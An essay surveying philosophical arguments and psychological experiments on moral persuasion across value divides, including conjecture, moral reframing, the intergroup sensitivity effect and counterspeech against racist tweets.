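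Disclosure seems to deal with most of the worry. A barrister who argues from a statute she privately thinks is silly deceives nobody, because everyone in court knows what her job is. But she would be cheating if she kept quiet about a later statute that she knew had reversed it. Likewise, a conjecturer has to believe that her conclusion follows from the listener's doctrine as a whole. If Sanders had known of verses that clearly supported the opposite conclusion, telling the students that he was Jewish would not have made it honest to leave those verses out. Wong's demand for an open mind is harder to justify, because someone can honestly say, "Nothing you tell me will change my view, but look at what your own book says."

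Micah Schwartzman has defended conjecture against the objections that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that an outsider lacks the authority to interpret someone else's doctrine. According to Stevens and Clayton's *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, he suggests that the speaker address the objection about authority by setting out her scholarly credentials. Some believers will reply that nobody can understand the faith without living it, or the Qur'an without reading it in Arabic. Schwartzman answers that a doctrine outsiders cannot learn about is a poor basis for laws they must obey. That is a good argument against imposing such laws, but it won't persuade the believer to listen to an outsider.

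Stevens and Clayton doubt that honesty is enough, because a sincere speaker can still seem to have a hidden motive. Listeners may assume that she has searched their scripture for liberal conclusions. They may find it arrogant of her to tell people who have prayed every day for fifty years that they have misunderstood their religion. Her disclosure can even make things worse, since it is unflattering to hear "I think this is false, but if I believed it…". Stevens and Clayton conclude that fellow believers should usually do the persuading. They concede that which strategy works better is an empirical question, and that religious people sometimes denounce someone whose beliefs are close to their own more fiercely than they denounce a nonbeliever.

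### Marshall on disrespect

The philosopher Colin Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, has a worry that goes beyond conjecture. He thinks that people hold on to many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying close to their friends or thinking well of themselves. They also treat these beliefs as proof that they reason well. Suppose a woman doubts that the climate is changing, and so does everyone in the small town where she lives. A persuader has three options:

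- He can ignore what the belief does for her and simply present the evidence. If he succeeds, she may lose her friends, so Marshall calls this insensitive.
- He can tell her that she only believes it to fit in. This insults her intelligence, and Marshall calls it uncivil.
- He can quietly allow for her motives, perhaps by flattering her a little and telling her about a farmer much like her neighbours. Marshall calls this manipulative, because the persuader is working on her psychology and hiding the fact.

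Marshall means only that each option is disrespectful by default, and that informed consent or a trusting friendship, for example, can change that. He doesn't think persuasion is generally wrong, but even a justified persuader may owe the woman an apology and should not be surprised if she resents him.

The first option is the least convincing part of the trilemma. Giving someone evidence leaves her free to weigh it against the friendships she might lose, and deciding for her that she is better off without the truth would be more insulting. Marshall grants that avoiding an argument can coddle people. His case against hidden techniques is stronger. He discusses door-to-door canvassers who listen without judging and tell stories about transgender people or undocumented immigrants. They appear open-minded, but their job is to change the voter's attitude, and they don't mention their training.

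Conjecture holds up fairly well here. Sanders did not ask the students to leave their church, so they did not risk losing what their faith did for them. He was also open about what he was doing. He did imply that they had missed something in their own Bible, which hurts their pride, but less than telling them that they believed it only to please their parents.

Marshall's most appealing alternative is to talk without trying to change anyone's mind. The blues musician Daryl Davis approached Roger Kelly, a Ku Klux Klan leader, because he wanted to understand Kelly's racist views. They talked for years, and Kelly eventually left the Klan. If Davis never meant to change Kelly's mind, he did not persuade him by O'Keefe's definition. It would also be unfair to expect the same patience from everyone the Klan hates.

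### Rorty on sad stories

The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that stories of suffering do more than arguments to widen people's moral concern. In *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* (1993), he discusses Serbs who murdered and raped Muslims in Bosnia but did not think they were violating human rights, because they did not count their victims as fully human. Rorty argues that it is useless to tell such people that everyone capable of reason deserves respect, since they will agree and then apply the principle only to people like themselves.

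Rorty recommended what he called sentimental education. If someone asks why he should care about a stranger who is no relation of his and whose habits disgust him, Rorty thought the best answer was a long, sad story about what it is like to be her, far from home, with a mother who would grieve for her. He gave novels such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* much of the credit for moral progress. He also thought people must feel safe before they will listen to such stories, because those who fear for their own families have little sympathy for others. He knew that this approach made the weak depend on the strong changing their feelings, and that many readers would find that repellent.

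Critics object that Rorty gives up the difference between convincing people and conditioning them. He did distinguish persuasion from force, but in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) he said that when people move from one whole way of talking to another, the distinction between reasons for the change and causes of it starts to lose its usefulness. Like *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) told a sad story, but it was about white Southerners after the Civil War, and it helped to revive the Klan. If stories only cause sympathy and don't give reasons for it, Rorty can say that he prefers the novel's effects, but not that its readers had better grounds for their feelings.

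Readers moved by *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did have better grounds for their feelings than admirers of *The Birth of a Nation*, and one can explain why without appealing to Kant. When Southerners accused Harriet Beecher Stowe of inventing the cruelties in her novel, she published a second book documenting that such things happened. A reader who wept over a mother sold away from her child could check whether owners really did this, and would find that they did. The film gave a false picture of black people in the postwar South, and its admirers would have had to ignore the evidence to go on feeling as they did. Marshall remarks that a puppeteer could make his puppet nod at an absurd claim as easily as at a sound one. A story convinces a listener, rather than conditioning him, when his sympathy would fade if he discovered that the story was false or wildly unrepresentative. Rorty could adopt this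 test without claiming that moral principles have foundations, but he would have to stop treating reasons and causes as much the same thing.

### How far can each method reach?

Fogelin's worry barely applies to the first two of the four degrees of distance. People who differ over the facts about the dole, or over how to rank hardship against self-reliance, share enough to argue normally. Taylor's method is especially useful for differences of ranking, because these often rest on confusion. A man may put self-reliance first and condemn everyone on the dole except his brother, who drew it for a year and then found work. An opponent can ask him why his brother is the only exception.

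At the third degree, the methods differ in what they can achieve. The strict moralist described earlier never breaks a promise and cares nothing for the suffering of strangers. Taylor's method fails unless the things he already accepts include some hidden concern for strangers. MacIntyre's could move him if his morality failed by its own standards. He might make two promises, find that he cannot keep both, and discover that his code gives him no way to choose which to break. A morality concerned with what promises do for people could give him an answer and explain why his own code couldn't. Rawls's method could win his support for a policy without changing his values. A speaker could argue that the government promised to support workers who lost their jobs, so the moralist should want it to pay. He would then vote for the dole but still not care about the workers. Only Rorty's method tries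 to give him a new basic value directly, by making him care about a family that has nothing to eat.

Almost all of these approaches fail at the fourth degree. The swindler who claims the dole under six names has no tradition that could fall into crisis and no doctrine from which to conjecture, and Taylor could appeal only to his tastes and plans. A sad story might still move him if he is fond of anyone. He might hear about an old man who went hungry because the money ran out, feel sorry for him and send him some cash. But he could keep claiming under all six names, because he can pity one victim without accepting that the others may hold him to account.

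## Which moral appeals change minds across a value divide?

Taylor's and Rawls's methods both work only if the listener holds some value the speaker can build on. Psychologists have measured how often people on opposite sides share such values and tested whether appealing to them changes minds. Most of the experiments compare American liberals with American conservatives, who disagree bitterly about abortion and guns but live under the same laws and often in the same families.

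### How far apart are liberals and conservatives?

Much of this research starts from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed in the 2000s. According to the theory, moral judgements are mostly intuitive and rest on a few basic concerns, usually these five: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers both sacredness and disgust. Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations because they hold groups together.

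The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to each concern. Respondents say, for example, whether it matters when judging an action that it showed love for one's country, and how far they agree that justice is the most important requirement for a society. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave the questionnaire to 375 Americans and scored the answers from 0 to 5. Liberals averaged 3.7 on the individualizing foundations and 1.8 on the binding ones, while conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9.

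These scores fit the usual summary, which *Partisan Animosity as Blame* repeats, that liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. On this view, liberals will blame conservatives for lacking compassion, and conservatives will blame liberals for lacking respect for the nation and its traditions. But the conservatives in the sample gave slightly more weight to care and fairness than to the other three, so a liberal who tells a conservative that a policy hurts people appeals to something the conservative cares about. Most of the difference looks like the second of the four degrees of distance, where people rank shared values differently. However, a liberal who gives purity no weight is at the third degree in an argument about purity.

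The questionnaire may also measure people's attitudes toward the groups it mentions, not just their values. A trade unionist who scores low on love of country might score high if asked about love of his union. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested this by rewriting the items. In the first of two experiments, 542 Americans answered either the original questionnaire or a version about liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. One item, for instance, became a claim about justice for liberals.

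When the items were about liberals, people at the liberal end of the political scale endorsed fairness about 1.4 points more, on a six-point scale, than people at the conservative end. When the items were about conservatives, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Liberals endorsed care slightly more whichever group the items were about. Across both experiments (958 participants in total), conservatives endorsed the binding foundations more than liberals did, even when the items described people in the political middle. Voelkel and Brandt therefore conclude that the two sides' answers differ partly because they hold different values and partly because people favor their own side.

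So naming a value the listener holds may not be enough to persuade them. A conservative can care about fairness and still be unmoved by an appeal to be fair to a group he associates with his opponents.

### What sixty societies have in common

American liberals and conservatives hold similar moral values by the world's standards. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked at a much wider range of societies. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory to predict that every society would praise seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting other people's property. They also criticise moral foundations theory for having no separate foundations for family, reciprocity, bravery or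 property.

To test the prediction, they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies across six regions. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anybody. Seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

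The result is less surprising than it looks. Under the coding rules, the phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough to count as evidence of approval, and an ethnographer could hardly have used either phrase in a way that counted as disapproval. The readers also agreed poorly at first about whether a passage concerned dividing disputed goods, because the third reader included sharing of every kind, and they settled their differences by discussion. On average, they found evidence on only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. Still, they would probably have noticed a society that despised courage or thought it shameful to help one's brother.

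But agreement was defined broadly, which matters for persuasion. Helping one's family included avenging a relative's death, and helping one's group included going to war for it. Respect for property meant not stealing "from your group at least". By these rules, the old man from Argos who believed that a killing must be avenged with another killing shares the common value of helping family, and Hare's islanders, who praise men for collecting scalps, share the common respect for bravery.

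Concrete moral rules vary far more than general values do. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 90 of 168 societies treated vengeance by a victim's kin as legitimate, and 38 of those made it a duty. So nearly everyone may believe in standing by their relatives, but societies disagree about whether that means killing someone. An outsider who wants to end a feud can expect to share some values with the people in it, such as wanting to protect their families. She still has to convince them that a court would protect their families better, or that the other side's families also matter.

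### Opponents seem worse than they are

People also misjudge how much they share with their opponents. Curtis Puryear and his colleagues asked Americans what share of the other party approved of plain wrongs such as embezzlement and child pornography. Democrats and Republicans guessed about 23 per cent, the researchers report in Scientific American, but the true figure was under 5 per cent for both parties. Participants still overestimated it when paid to be accurate, so they were probably not just venting.

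Subtler measures show the same tendency. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* found that each side exaggerates the difference between their values, mostly by underestimating how much the other side shares its own. People also exaggerate how strongly typical members of their own side hold its values. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes research with moral dilemmas in which liberals and conservatives each assumed that the other side cared less about moral norms, though the two groups' own answers did not reliably differ in how much they cared.

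Such mistakes can keep people from trying to persuade each other. Someone who thinks his opponents don't mind cruelty won't bother to tell them that a policy is cruel. The mistaken belief that opponents accept plainly wrong acts seems fairly easy to correct, at least briefly. People became more willing to work with the other side after Puryear and his colleagues told them that a single opponent condemned such acts. But PsyPost's *people tend to exaggerate the immorality of their political opponents* notes that most of the studies used online samples, and that nobody knows how long the correction lasts.

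### Arguing from the listener's values

In moral reframing, a speaker keeps her conclusion but changes the reasons she gives to appeal to the listener's values. Sanders did this at Liberty University.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer did much of the early work on moral reframing. Conservationists who want to win over conservatives, for example, might appeal to purity by describing a polluted river as contaminated or defiled. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which conservatives were more receptive to such environmental appeals.

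In 2015, Feinberg and Willer published experiments on four political positions, including support for universal healthcare, same-sex marriage and military spending. According to Voelkel and Feinberg's *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (2017), arguments for conservative policies did not move liberals when they appealed to conservative values, but increased liberals' support when they appealed to liberal values. Conservatives likewise became more supportive of liberal policies when the arguments appealed to conservative values rather than liberal ones. Jansson and Strimling find the evidence more mixed. They argue that the experiments were not designed to detect whether conservatives would also respond to care and fairness, because Feinberg and Willer expected they wouldn't.

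People don't seem to reframe by instinct. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) point out in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* that Feinberg and Willer's participants mostly argued from their own values and rarely reframed, even when they could win a cash prize for being persuasive. The Americans who thought a quarter of their opponents approved of embezzlement may have had a similar difficulty, because a speaker can't easily appeal to values she doesn't know her listener has.

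Reframing may not cost a politician the supporters she already has. In a later study by Voelkel and Willer, conservatives and moderates gave more support to a progressive economic platform when it appealed to patriotism, family and tradition, and Jansson and Strimling note that liberals' support did not fall. They also cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that found matching messages to audiences can change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, especially when the message fits people's goals, beliefs and values. Much of the research on matching concerns things other than morality, though, such as whether a message stresses gains or losses.

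### Turning people against their own candidate

Voelkel and Feinberg tried reframing on a harder subject, the 2016 American presidential election. About ten weeks before the vote, they showed each of 397 people one of two short messages against Donald Trump. The loyalty message said he had been disloyal to the country to serve his own interests and had dodged the draft during the Vietnam War. The fairness message said he discriminated against Muslims and encouraged prejudice. Everyone then rated Trump on three scales from 0 to 100.

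Among the 85 conservatives, those who read the fairness message put their likelihood of voting for Trump at 75 on average, and those who read the loyalty message put it at 56. Conservatives who read the loyalty message also felt colder towards him and were less ready to accept him as president. Moderates and liberals gave much the same answers after either message.

The second experiment repeated this with Hillary Clinton and 392 new participants. Its fairness message said that she had taken millions of dollars from Wall Street banks for a few speeches while Americans suffered in a recession. Its loyalty message said that she had failed the ambassador and soldiers at Benghazi, in Libya. Liberals put their likelihood of voting for her at 63 after the fairness message and 76 after the loyalty message. They were equally willing to accept her as president after either message.

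The Clinton results are weaker than this comparison suggests. To show that a message works because it fits a group's values, researchers need evidence that its effect differs between groups, called an interaction. Otherwise the fairness message might just have been the better attack. All three interactions were statistically significant in the Trump experiment. In the Clinton experiment, the interaction for warmth fell just short of significance, and those for voting and for accepting her as president were clearly not significant. Voelkel and Feinberg acknowledge this and advise caution.

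Neither experiment had a group that read no message, so even the stronger result, a gap of 19 points, is ambiguous. The loyalty message might have turned conservatives against Trump, or they might have rallied to him after reading that he was unfair to Muslims. The second would be backlash, which experiments on condemnation by outsiders test more directly.

The two messages also contained different accusations. Only one group of conservatives learned about the draft, or was reminded of it, from the message they read. An opponent who says that Trump mistreats Muslims and then says that he betrayed soldiers has added a second complaint rather than reworded the first. Real persuaders often have to do this, because some facts bear on loyalty and others on fairness. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the value and how much from the particular story.

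### Masks, loyalty and freedom

Kaplan and colleagues used control groups and followed up a week later. In June 2020, they surveyed 533 Americans about face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Conservatives opposed masks more strongly than liberals did. When asked why they might not wear one, 35 per cent of conservatives and 3 per cent of liberals selected the answer that wearing a mask was their choice. People who cared more about loyalty, or identified more strongly with America, also tended to oppose masks more. The researchers concluded that conservatives might respond to appeals to loyalty and freedom.

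They then showed 597 conservatives one of five videos, most of them about three minutes long. The loyalty video presented masks as a way to protect the community and America. The liberty video said masks would help people avoid lockdowns and keep their freedom. A third video gave only scientific information, a fourth combined all three approaches, and a control video did not mention the benefits of masks.

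People who watched the loyalty video had weaker beliefs against masks than the control group, both immediately and a week later. The combined video made a difference only on the first day. The science and liberty videos made no detectable difference at either time. Even on the first day, the choice of video accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs. A week later, the overall test for differences among the five groups was no longer significant, although the planned comparison of the loyalty and control groups was.

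The liberty video failed even though many conservatives had given freedom as their reason for going without a mask. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that its argument was too demanding. Masks preserve freedom by preventing lockdowns only if masks work, and many viewers doubted that they did. Like the remark about Greta Garbo in Stevenson's example, reframing appeals to something the listener already cares about, but the listener still has to accept the facts that connect that concern to the conclusion.

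The experiment gives little reason to think that the videos changed behaviour. The researchers' planned analyses found no effect on how often people said they wore masks. In a further analysis that adjusted for how much people liked the video, those who watched the loyalty video reported wearing masks more around family and friends. The paper's abstract says they did so "in public", but the results show no effect in public or in crowded places. Even the effect around family and friends is doubtful, because the video itself affects how much people like it, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can produce misleading results. A conservative who no longer thinks masks are useless but still doesn't wear one is like Anna, who came to think cockfighting was wrong but kept watching it.

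### People who hold an opinion for moral reasons

In politics, people who see an issue in moral terms are usually harder to persuade than people who see it as a practical matter. An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes experiments in which the psychologist Andrew Luttrell and his colleagues tested whether this depends on the type of argument. They recruited hundreds of Americans who favoured legalizing marijuana, some for moral reasons and some not, and gave each one of two essays against it. The moral essay said that legalization would unfairly harm marginalized groups and create exploitative industries. The practical essay said that it would be expensive and difficult to regulate.

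The practical essay worked worst on people who supported legalization for moral reasons. They found the moral essay more persuasive. For people whose support had nothing to do with morality, the moral essay was no better than the practical one, and sometimes worse. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with recycling.

Luttrell explains that someone with a moral attitude cares about being right, so an argument that ignores morality doesn't address his reason for holding it. This counts against the common advice to avoid moral talk with foreigners and political opponents and stick to costs and benefits. If villagers think they have a duty to keep a custom, a campaigner who tells them it is bad for tourism gives them nothing to weigh against that duty, even if she seems more tactful than one who says the custom hurts people.

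The result doesn't show that every moral argument would work. The marijuana essay was about unfairness and exploitation, which presumably already worried many supporters of legalization. They might have been much less impressed by an essay calling the drug impure. Both groups of supporters were also Americans who could easily imagine the industries and neighbourhoods the essay described.

### Nine issues and two kinds of argument

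Jansson and Strimling tested which kinds of moral argument persuade which people. They suspected that earlier research had drawn the wrong contrast. If conservatives care about all five moral foundations and liberals mainly about care and fairness, then arguments based on care and fairness should persuade both groups, while arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity should persuade only conservatives.

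The researchers chose nine positions and wrote two arguments of similar length for each, one individualizing and one binding. Five positions were against pornography, extramarital affairs, racist speeches, suicide and police violence. The other four were for a larger role for government, universal healthcare, military funding and same-sex marriage. The individualizing argument for banning pornography was that the business exploits women and exposes them to abuse, and the binding argument was that pornography is indecent and makes people see sexuality in a perverted way. For universal healthcare, the individualizing argument was that everyone should be able to see a doctor, and the binding argument was that universal coverage would purify America of infectious diseases and keep it strong against its enemies.

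The experiment ran in 2018 and took place in two stages:

1. Participants rated their agreement with all nine positions on a scale from −100 to 100.
2. About a week later, the researchers assigned them at random to read individualizing arguments, binding arguments or none, and they rated the positions again.

The researchers then averaged each person's change over the nine issues. This is what they found for the liberals and conservatives among the 375 people who passed the attention checks:

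| Arguments read | Average change, liberals | Average change, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| Loyalty, authority or purity | −5.5 | +4.5 |
| Care or fairness | +5.6 | +5.7 |

Arguments that fitted people's values raised their agreement by about five points. People who read no argument became slightly less favourable during the week, so the effect compared with them was eight or nine points. Conservatives responded about equally to arguments based on care and fairness and to those based on binding values. Liberals responded to the care and fairness arguments. Their agreement fell slightly after reading the binding arguments, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

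The successful arguments shifted people's average position across nine issues by about 0.44 to 0.54 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a moderate effect. Answers on any single issue varied much more than these averages, with a standard deviation of about 48 points, so a nine-point shift would be hard to see on one issue alone. On a 200-point scale, most people presumably stayed on the side they started on after reading a two-sentence argument.

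Values predicted the change better than politics did. Among people who read individualizing arguments, each extra point on the individualizing scale was associated with about 11 points more change, and once the researchers accounted for these scores, being liberal or conservative made no difference. The same was true of binding arguments and binding scores, although the link was weaker. A persuader who knows what a listener values therefore doesn't need to know how he votes. Participants filled in the values questionnaire after reading the arguments, which might have influenced their answers, but average scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

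The experiment has other limits. On three of the nine issues, the binding arguments moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction, which the hypothesis did not predict. All participants were Americans recruited from a website that pays people for small tasks. They rated each position only once, immediately after reading the argument for it, so the five-point effect might not have lasted.

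If the result holds up, liberals who want to persuade conservatives can often use the same arguments about harm and fairness that they would have used anyway. Conservatives who want to persuade liberals have to recast their arguments in terms of harm and fairness, because appeals to purity or authority probably won't move them. Jansson and Strimling think this helps to explain why American opinion has mostly moved in a liberal direction. They cite research on 74 moral issues over 44 years, in which the balance of individualizing arguments for and against a position explained more than half of the variation in how quickly opinion moved. That research is correlational, but the experiment shows how such arguments could have driven the change.

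The experiment is harder to reconcile with the one about Trump, in which conservatives responded less to fairness than to loyalty. The fairness argument in the Trump experiment was about Muslims, whom many conservatives may associate with their opponents. Voelkel and Brandt found that liberals and conservatives differed most over fairness when the people to be treated fairly were liberals. So the conservatives in the Trump experiment may have cared about fairness without wanting to extend it to Muslims. If so, a persuader needs to do what Rorty recommended and get them to see Muslims as people like themselves.

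### Arguments between strangers online

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh studied everyday arguments, in which nobody assigns the messages at random. Their data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Posters who are persuaded award the commenter a "delta." The researchers analyzed exchanges between the poster and a single commenter, using posts from 2013 to 2015 on social, ethical and political questions.

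They used a language model to label which of 19 basic values each comment expressed or opposed. The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and includes achievement and concern for all people. They then took 135 posts on which at least one commenter had won a delta and another had failed to, and measured how much the two people's expressed values differed at the start and over the whole exchange.

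The odds of winning a delta were about a third lower when the difference over the whole exchange was one standard deviation larger, but the difference at the start did not predict who would win one. In a separate sample, 704 commenters were slightly more likely to persuade posters whose values resembled those the commenters expressed elsewhere on the forum. Successful commenters did not depart from their usual values more than unsuccessful ones. They may have appealed to those of their own values that mattered to the poster, which would make their arguments more sincere than reframing in the laboratory usually is.

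This research shows an association and can't establish that aligning values caused anyone to change their mind. The cause could run the other way, because a poster who is starting to agree with a commenter will naturally begin talking about the things she has stressed, and the final measurement may include the comment in which he concedes. Exchanges that ended in a delta also averaged 3.8 comments, against 2.6 in the others, which gave both people more chances to express the same values. The researchers chose not to adjust for length because they thought longer conversations might be part of how alignment comes about. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that patient or clever commenters both keep a conversation going and win deltas, with values having little effect.

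The posters had also asked to be persuaded, so they may not be typical of people who share their views. Most ranchers, for example, would refuse to invite strangers to talk them out of eating beef.

### Listening first

The door-to-door canvassers whom Marshall criticised find out what voters value by asking them. In their method, called deep canvassing, the canvasser and the voter exchange personal stories. The canvasser might talk about a transgender friend and then ask the voter whether anyone has ever treated him as though he didn't belong.

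In deep canvassing, the voter supplies his own moral example. If he remembers how a foreman once humiliated him, he may see for himself why humiliation is bad for someone else. A campaigner who uses reframing, by contrast, has to guess what her audience values, and she may guess wrong, as the makers of the liberty video perhaps did. The two methods can also be combined, since a canvasser who has listened to a man talk about his church for ten minutes has a good idea of which arguments he will take seriously.

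We can't judge from the experiments on reframing how well persuasion works in conversation, because their participants read a few sentences or watched a video, and nobody replied to anything they said. In a fair test, canvassers would discuss the issue at some homes and something unrelated at others. A separate organisation would then survey both groups weeks or months later, so that people did not feel obliged to please the canvasser.

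### Beyond one country

These experiments rely on a lot of common ground between American liberals and conservatives, who speak the same language, know the same history, and know what a draft dodger is. In Jansson and Strimling's sample, both sides scored above 3 out of 5 on care and fairness. So the experiments mostly concern people at the second degree of distance. They provide much less evidence about the strict moralist to whom the suffering of strangers means nothing, and almost none about the swindler who accepts no moral standards.

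Communities that are further apart may need reframing more, but it is also harder to do, because the speaker has to understand the other community's value well enough to use it. An American can write a passable argument that appeals to other Americans' loyalty after reading a questionnaire. To write one for the Kikuyu mother, she would first have to know whether loyalty there meant loyalty to husband, age-mates, clan or ancestors, and the mother would notice a mistake immediately.

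The speaker's identity would also matter more than it did in these experiments, where participants mostly saw arguments that weren't attributed to a particular person. An outsider who appeals to a village's ancestors has a foreign nationality and accent, and may be funded by a foreign government. Jansson and Strimling recommend that future research vary who delivers the argument, since people may accept from their own side what they would reject from the other. A useful experiment would have a village elder and a foreign visitor make the same appeal in the same words, then check what people were doing a year later.

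## Does condemnation by outsiders change views or harden them?

Psychologists have run experiments much like the one with the village elder and the foreign visitor, using criticism instead of an appeal. Participants all read the same complaint about their own group, but some are told that a fellow member wrote it and others that an outsider did. They then rate the critic and the complaint. People are usually less receptive to the outsider. Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues reported this in 2002 and called it the intergroup sensitivity effect.

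In the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it no one else can* (2004), Hornsey said he had found that Australians, Queenslanders, Muslims and university students were more defensive when outsiders criticised their group than when members did. He thought this was because people assume that a member who criticises the group wants to help it, but suspect an outsider of hostility or rivalry. He added that this defensiveness doesn't seem to be an objective response to the critic's qualifications or experience. Better arguments may not help either, because according to *Shooting the messenger* (2013), people reject outside critics of their group whether the critics argue well or badly. A foreign doctor who brings the Kikuyu mother excellent evidence about infections could therefore be received no better than a tourist who has only a strong opinion.

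### A rule against meddling

Three experiments in the Netherlands, held during the debate about refugees, suggest that loyalty to one's own group doesn't fully explain why people prefer internal critics to external ones. *Rules of engagement* reports that participants had this preference even when the target was somebody else's group, and that they marked down members of their own group who criticised others, neither of which loyalty can explain. Participants seem to have followed a general rule that people should leave other groups' faults to those groups. Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006) had suggested something similar in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, where they called the effect a matter of social convention. The rule resembles the idea that a meddler has no standing to blame.

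The Dutch participants also thought internal critics were more constructive and more expert. This is often a reasonable guess, since someone who grew up in a village usually knows more about it than a visitor does.

Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticise the group in front of outsiders than in front of other members. If Ruth denounces slavery in a foreign newspaper, she may lose part of the advantage of being a local.

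Researchers have repeated the basic result in new settings. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023), for instance, reports it among African American, European American and Latinx students. But Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, argue that most of the classic experiments had too few participants and relied on questionnaire answers that had no consequences.

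The effect is also easy to mistake for backlash. Suppose villagers who have heard no criticism of a custom rate it at 8 out of 10, those who hear a visitor criticise it rate it at 7, and those who hear the same words from an elder rate it at 5. The villagers are more receptive to the elder, but the visitor has still lowered their rating. A researcher who compares only the visitor with the elder cannot tell this case from one in which the visitor raised the rating to 9.

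If suspicion of motives causes the effect, an outsider should do better when she has something to lose by speaking. The size of the effect also depends on how a critic explains the group's failings, so an outsider can reduce it by changing her explanation. The simplest remedy is to let an insider speak. Liang (2021), in *Intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, cites evidence that people who identify strongly with a group may criticise it when they believe its norms are harming it. Even the most loyal villagers may therefore be potential allies for an outsider.

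### Rebuking strangers on Twitter

Unlike most of this research, experiments on social media record what people do after a rebuke and compare them with people who received none. For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), Munger searched Twitter in the summer of 2015 for white men who had just directed the most offensive anti-black slur at another user. He excluded men who seemed to be joking with friends, which left 242 participants. Some received no rebuke. The rest received one from an account he controlled, reminding them that such language hurts real people.

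Munger varied the apparent race of the accounts' owners and the number of followers. The cartoon portraits differed only in skin colour, and the names sounded white or black. Some accounts had ten followers or fewer, and others had a little over 500, which he had bought.

Only the white accounts with many followers made a detectable difference. Over the first week, the men they rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than men in the control group. The difference was 0.11 a day over a month and was no longer detectable after two months. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in that month, or nearly four fewer uses per man.

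This fits the theory of proleptic blame, which says that a rebuke works when the target wants the blamer's respect. Munger prefers an explanation based on norms. He told Vice News, in *Twitter bots can fight racism if they're white and popular*, that people can learn what is normal for people like them from a message sent by someone in their own group, but not from one sent by anyone else. In Bicchieri's terms, the men may have changed their expectations about what other white men would tolerate without changing their opinion of black people.

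We can't be confident that a rebuke from a popular white account reduces use of the slur more than one from a popular black account. Munger compared each kind of account with the control group, and each group had only about 50 men. The men rebuked by the other three kinds of account also used the slur somewhat less, though not by enough to rule out chance.

Munger did find one case of backlash, among the 84 men who had shown their real name or a photograph of themselves. In the first week, those rebuked by a black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day than those in the control group. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because each of the five groups had only about 17 of these men and Munger had expected rebukes to work best on men who identified themselves.

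### What the rebuke says

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) kept the speaker constant and varied the message. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they replied to people who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets, using accounts that revealed nothing about the owner's sex, race or nationality. They analysed 1,350 users, including a control group. One type of reply appealed to empathy, for example by saying that such language really hurts African Americans. Another warned the user that friends and family could see the tweet. The third was a joke, a picture of an animal with a caption asking the user to stop tweeting.

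Neither the warnings nor the jokes had a consistent effect. Compared with the control group, people who received the empathetic reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet and posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. The drop in xenophobic tweets was of borderline statistical significance, and so was the increase in deletions after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes.

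The same people also posted about 92 fewer tweets in total, and the share of their tweets that was xenophobic did not detectably change. So the reply may have made them tweet less in general without making them any less hostile to foreigners, though that is still an improvement for the people they used to insult.

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger experiment on 2,102 tweets. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) compared plain disapproval with three kinds of reply that asked senders to see things from the minority's side. One of these asked senders to compare their tweet with times when other people had attacked them online. In the control group, 5.1 per cent of senders deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7 per cent of those who received replies about the minority's point of view and 6.6 per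 cent of those who received plain disapproval. The difference between disapproval and the control group might be due to chance. So might the differences between disapproval and the other replies, so the experiment doesn't show that plain disapproval is a mistake. None of the replies clearly reduced the share of xenophobic tweets that people sent over the following month.

Of the senders' 418 replies, 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the insult or attacked the account that had objected to it. Some senders deleted their tweets, but a campaigner who read only the replies would miss this and conclude that she had only made people angry.

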